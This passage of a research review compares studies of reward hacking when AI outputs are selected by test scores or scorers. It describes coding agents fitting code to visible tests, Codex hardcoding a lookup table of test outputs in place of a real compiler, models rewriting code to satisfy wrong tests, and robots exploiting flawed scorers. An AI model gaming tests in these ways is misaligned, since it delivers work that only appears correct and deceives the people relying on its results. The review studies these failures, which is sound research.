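In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied selection on measured results. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). Each agent received a specification and a set of visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the specification required. The researchers measured hacking as the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

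An outer program repeatedly asked the agent for a new version of the code, using one of three search strategies:

- *Linear* always builds on the latest version and returns the last one.
- *Autoresearch* also works in a single chain but keeps the version with the best visible score.
- *AIDE* grows a tree of versions and usually expands the one with the best visible score.

Nearly every combination of agent and strategy came close to a perfect visible score, but the hidden scores varied widely, and no strategy was consistently safer. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 percentage points between visible and hidden scores under all three strategies. Codex had its best hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

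Searching longer didn't remove the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started fairly small and grew in later steps. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap stayed large throughout and often increased. The typical gap also grew under AIDE and Linear but stayed flatter under Autoresearch.

Under Linear, the outer program never chooses between versions, yet the gap grew more than under Autoresearch, which does select. Choosing among finished versions therefore can't be the whole explanation. Within each step, the agent reads the test results and repairs whatever failed, so it can fit its code to the visible tests without a selector. The comparison is imperfect because it averages over agents that responded differently to each strategy.

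Selection did decide the outcome in the most extreme case, in which Codex had to write a C compiler. Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that recognized each test program and returned the stored output. AIDE selected this later version, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

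Choosing between those two programs takes at most one bit of selection. Selection picked the table because Codex had produced it and it scored higher on the visible tests, as with the draft that looks up three medians.

Deliberate exploits like this one caused less than half of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs, they more often found features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its code for grouping rows couldn't use columns from a joined table. A human programmer who relied on the same tests could easily make this mistake, and many people would call it a bug.

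The worst gaps were larger on larger programs, with the 90th percentile of the gap rising by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference version. The visible tests scored a finished program in every task, so this trend doesn't show an effect of horizon. A larger program has more places where features can fail to fit together, whatever the horizon of the optimization.

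### Hacking through feedback alone

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that feedback can produce reward hacking without any choice among candidates. The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of GPT-3.5 scored and commented on an essay, and a second copy rewrote it in response. Each essay went through five rounds, with one rewrite per round, so N was always 1.

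The model's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. A separate copy of the model that saw each essay on its own gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the repeated exchange and not simply from using a model as judge. The inflation was no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the earlier conversation. GPT-4 showed a weaker effect. Pan and colleagues describe a concurrent study in which a model rewrote tweets to attract more engagement and the tweets became more toxic.

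*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in programming. Models received feedback from tests, some of which were deliberately wrong. In one example, the model's first program passed every correct test and failed only the two wrong ones. After seeing one of those failures, the model changed its program to satisfy the wrong test, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests. Both open and proprietary models replaced correct programs with incorrect ones in this way.

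Their training method gives each program credit only for its own result, so it is step-myopic. They justify this by arguing that a model can write a correct program at the next turn however bad the last one was. Adding misleading feedback to the training data made the models more resistant to it but did not solve the problem. A short training horizon wouldn't be expected to solve it, because a model can write a program to satisfy a wrong test in a single step.

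Comparing selection with no selection is harder in these experiments because an agent that reads its own test results may already be hacking at N = 1.

### Robots that plan with a flawed scorer

Robot planning makes it easier to vary selection strength alone. In the main experiments by Bakshi and Bose, a planner generated 256 candidate sequences of the next 20 actions by adding noise to the plan of a *cloned policy*, a model that imitates recorded behaviour. A scorer rated the sequences, and the planner averaged them, giving more weight to higher scores. It carried out the first action of the average and then planned again. A temperature setting controlled how strongly the average favoured the highest-scoring sequences, while the scorer, the number of candidates and the 20-step horizon stayed the same.

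The table shows the true return, the reward the designers actually wanted. The first two tasks use simulated walking robots and scorers trained on crowdsourced comparisons. In the other two, a robot arm opens a drawer or slides a plate, and the scorers were trained on 500 synthetic comparisons.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy without search | 412 | 502 | 898 | 1,111 |
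| Learned scorer, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 950 |
| Learned scorer, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 436 |
| Perfect scorer, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

Hard search with a learned scorer did worse than gentle search on all four tasks, and worse than no search at all. With a perfect scorer, which rated plans by the true reward, the same hard search improved results on three of the four. Selection strength and horizon were identical in the last two rows, so the difference comes from the scorer.

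The exception was Hopper, a one-legged robot. Even with a perfect scorer, its return fell from 575 under gentle search to 396 under hard search, because the robot often fell over later in the episode. The short horizon caused this loss, since the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and plans that ended in a fall looked good over those steps.

Ordinary checks did not reveal which scorers were unsafe. One scorer for the drawer agreed with 97% of the human comparisons held back for testing, but under hard search the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. In recorded episodes, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. Another drawer scorer ranked 88% of held-back pairs correctly, but its scores correlated only 0.07 with the true return across the planner's own candidates, so it was nearly useless for choosing between them.

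Bakshi and Bose also tested best-of-N on single actions, with noisy copies of the cloned policy's action as candidates. Taking one noisy action at each step gave a return of 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. With a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, choosing the best of 16 reduced these returns to 530 and 375. On the plate task, selection already lowered the return at N = 4. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat a single noisy action at every N, and a perfect scorer did better still.

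Four bits of selection per action were therefore enough to do serious damage, and training the scorer on more data removed the damage with N unchanged. Repeating the selection at every step probably contributes to the damage. In the planning experiments, hard search often improved the average decision but did very badly in the worst state, and a robot that makes 150 or 200 decisions has many chances to reach such a state.

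*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* found a smaller effect with a general-purpose robot model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. At each decision, the system sampled up to 75 short sequences of movements, simulated each for five control steps and chose the one with the best combination of safety and progress. The experimenters deliberately added errors to the simulation, such as noise in the positions of objects. The experiment covered 60 simulated cases, with ten runs per setting.

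| Average over 60 cases | Safe completion | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, flawed scorer | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, perfect scorer | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Even with a flawed scorer, strong selection was slightly safer on average than none, but it lost most of the safety benefit of a perfect scorer. Some tasks went much worse. When the robot had to place a banana, the violation rate rose from 40% to 80% as N increased from 5 to 50. The experimenters picked out such cases after seeing the results, and each rate comes from only ten runs, so the average is better evidence.

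A further analysis examined saved decisions with noise in the objects' positions. A stricter rule first excluded every movement that the scorer predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining movement with the most progress. The rule still picked an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it had five candidates and in 161 when it had 75. More candidates gave it more chances to find a movement that looked safe but wasn't. However, the analysis left out decisions where no candidate looked safe, which numbered 268 with five candidates and zero with 75. Part of the rise may therefore come from difficult decisions that were included only with 75 candidates.

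### Selecting the agents themselves

Hacking can also decrease under repeated selection. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves the code around a language model, including its search strategy, prompts and memory. The work comes from Weco AI, which also produced SpecBench and develops AIDE.

Over eight days, one agent proposed 99 rewrites of another agent's code. Each working version attempted a set of AI research tasks on a fixed budget, guided by public scores. The system then graded that version's solutions on hidden data and kept the rewrite only if its grade beat the best so far. It kept seven, and each became the starting point for the next proposals.

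The experimenters then measured hacking on a kind of task not used in the selection, which was writing faster kernels (small programs for graphics processors). The agents saw how fast each kernel ran on its own. The experimenters also used it in training three neural networks. They counted a hack if the kernel seemed more than 2% faster on its own but crashed during training or kept less than half of the speedup there.

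The original agent hacked on 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and network. The rate fell to 39% for the version accepted at step 47 and 32% for the one accepted at step 85. Weco's engineers had also developed an agent by hand, and it hacked on 39%.

Selection strength alone would not predict this fall. Choosing the best of 100 independent versions applies at most 6.6 bits of selection, and the total here may have been higher because each accepted rewrite shaped the later ones. The hidden grade plausibly explains why so much selection did not encourage hacking. Across this run and two others, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best version on the public scores. A system that selected on the public scores could have kept some of those rewrites.

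The evidence is limited, though, because the fall from 55% to 32% is a drop from about 21 combinations to 12 in a single line of agents, and Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused it. One possible cause is an instruction in the final agent's prompts that warned the model about hidden tests and told it to prefer solutions that generalize. If this explains the fall, selection made the agent safer by changing what it was likely to produce.

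### What the hacking follows

| Study | Selection | What the scorer sees | How far ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | Best of 4 or 8 commands at each turn | Commands before they run | Whole task, by judgement | Hacking 0.9% without selection, 0.7% with it |
| Zhao and colleagues | Repeated new versions of a program | Visible test results | Finished program | Gap persists and often grows |
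| Bakshi and Bose, single actions | Best of 16 at each step | Actions before they run | One action | Worse than no selection with 500 comparisons, better with 2,000 |
| *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* | Best of 75 at each decision | Simulated results | Five control steps | Violations 9.1% with a flawed scorer, 4.5% with a perfect one |
| Srikanth and colleagues | Best of successive rewrites of an agent | Results on hidden data | Complete research runs | Hacking falls from 55% to 32% |

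Selection strength explains little of the difference between these studies. With eight candidates and Kimi-K3 as selector, K2-Horizon took 34 turns on average, which puts the $N^T$ ceiling at about 100 bits, yet hacks were rarer than without selection. In the compiler task, a one-bit choice was enough to replace a real program with a table. Strength does matter within a single setup such as the robot experiments, but stronger selection did harm there only when the scorer was poor.

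The scorer's horizon also doesn't track the hacking well. Scorers that looked only one action or a few steps ahead still selected bad movements, while scoring complete research runs was associated with less hacking. Only the mteb-retrieve case clearly shows a selector choosing early steps toward a shortcut whose benefit comes later. It supports the worry about long horizons, but it is a single case, and none of the five studies counted hacks while varying only the horizon.

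The information a scorer has, including whether it has measured results, seems to matter mainly because it affects how well the scorer can tell good candidates from bad ones. Bhandari and colleagues' selector judged commands before they ran, and their study found a low rate. SpecBench, where the search used measured results, found much larger problems. This contrast fits the idea behind MONA. But Bakshi and Bose's best-of-16 also judged actions in advance, and it did serious damage with a weak scorer. When Srikanth and colleagues selected on measured results, hacking fell.

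Scorer quality is the best predictor of the four. In both robot studies, changing only the scorer changed the outcome substantially, and tests on hidden data revealed rewrites that only looked better on public scores. Scorer quality is partly predictive by definition, since nobody can hack a scorer that always agrees with the designers. The more useful finding is that a scorer's general accuracy is a poor guide to its quality on the particular candidates an agent produces.

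Improving the scorer does not always narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points because the agent struggled to satisfy more tests on closely interdependent code.

### Low rates, small N and different definitions

The low hacking rate on Terminal-Bench may reflect the tasks and the models more than selection. Only four of the 430 unselected successes were hacks, so in most runs the selector probably had no hack to choose. N was also at most 8, and the selectors were stronger than the models whose commands they judged. A weaker selector, or tasks with more tempting shortcuts, could give a different result. The check covered only successful attempts, so it missed any failed hacks.

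The studies also measured different things. Bhandari and colleagues counted deliberate shortcuts, Zhao and colleagues measured a difference between test scores, and the robot studies measured lost reward or broken safety rules. An agent that makes an honest attempt at a database but builds a faulty one adds to the score difference in SpecBench but would not be counted as hacking on Terminal-Bench.

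Even within one study, the definition of hacking can affect the measured rate more than selection does. Bhandari and colleagues used a broader definition when they had a model check attempts at 36 of the harder tasks for 28 kinds of bad behaviour. Without selection, the model flagged 58% of Qwen's attempts and 18% of K2-Horizon's for relying on tests that could not fail. Such tests resemble the trivial ones in the MONA experiments, although here they did not affect the official score. Selection lowered the rate by 14 to 17 percentage points for Qwen, the weaker model, and made no significant difference for K2-Horizon.

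A more informative experiment would use tasks with planted shortcuts, like those of Prasad and colleagues, where agents hack often enough to measure. The experimenters could vary N, select either single actions or complete runs, and show the selector either the proposed action or the resulting public score. Until someone does this, the low rate on Terminal-Bench is weak evidence that turn-level selection is safe in general.
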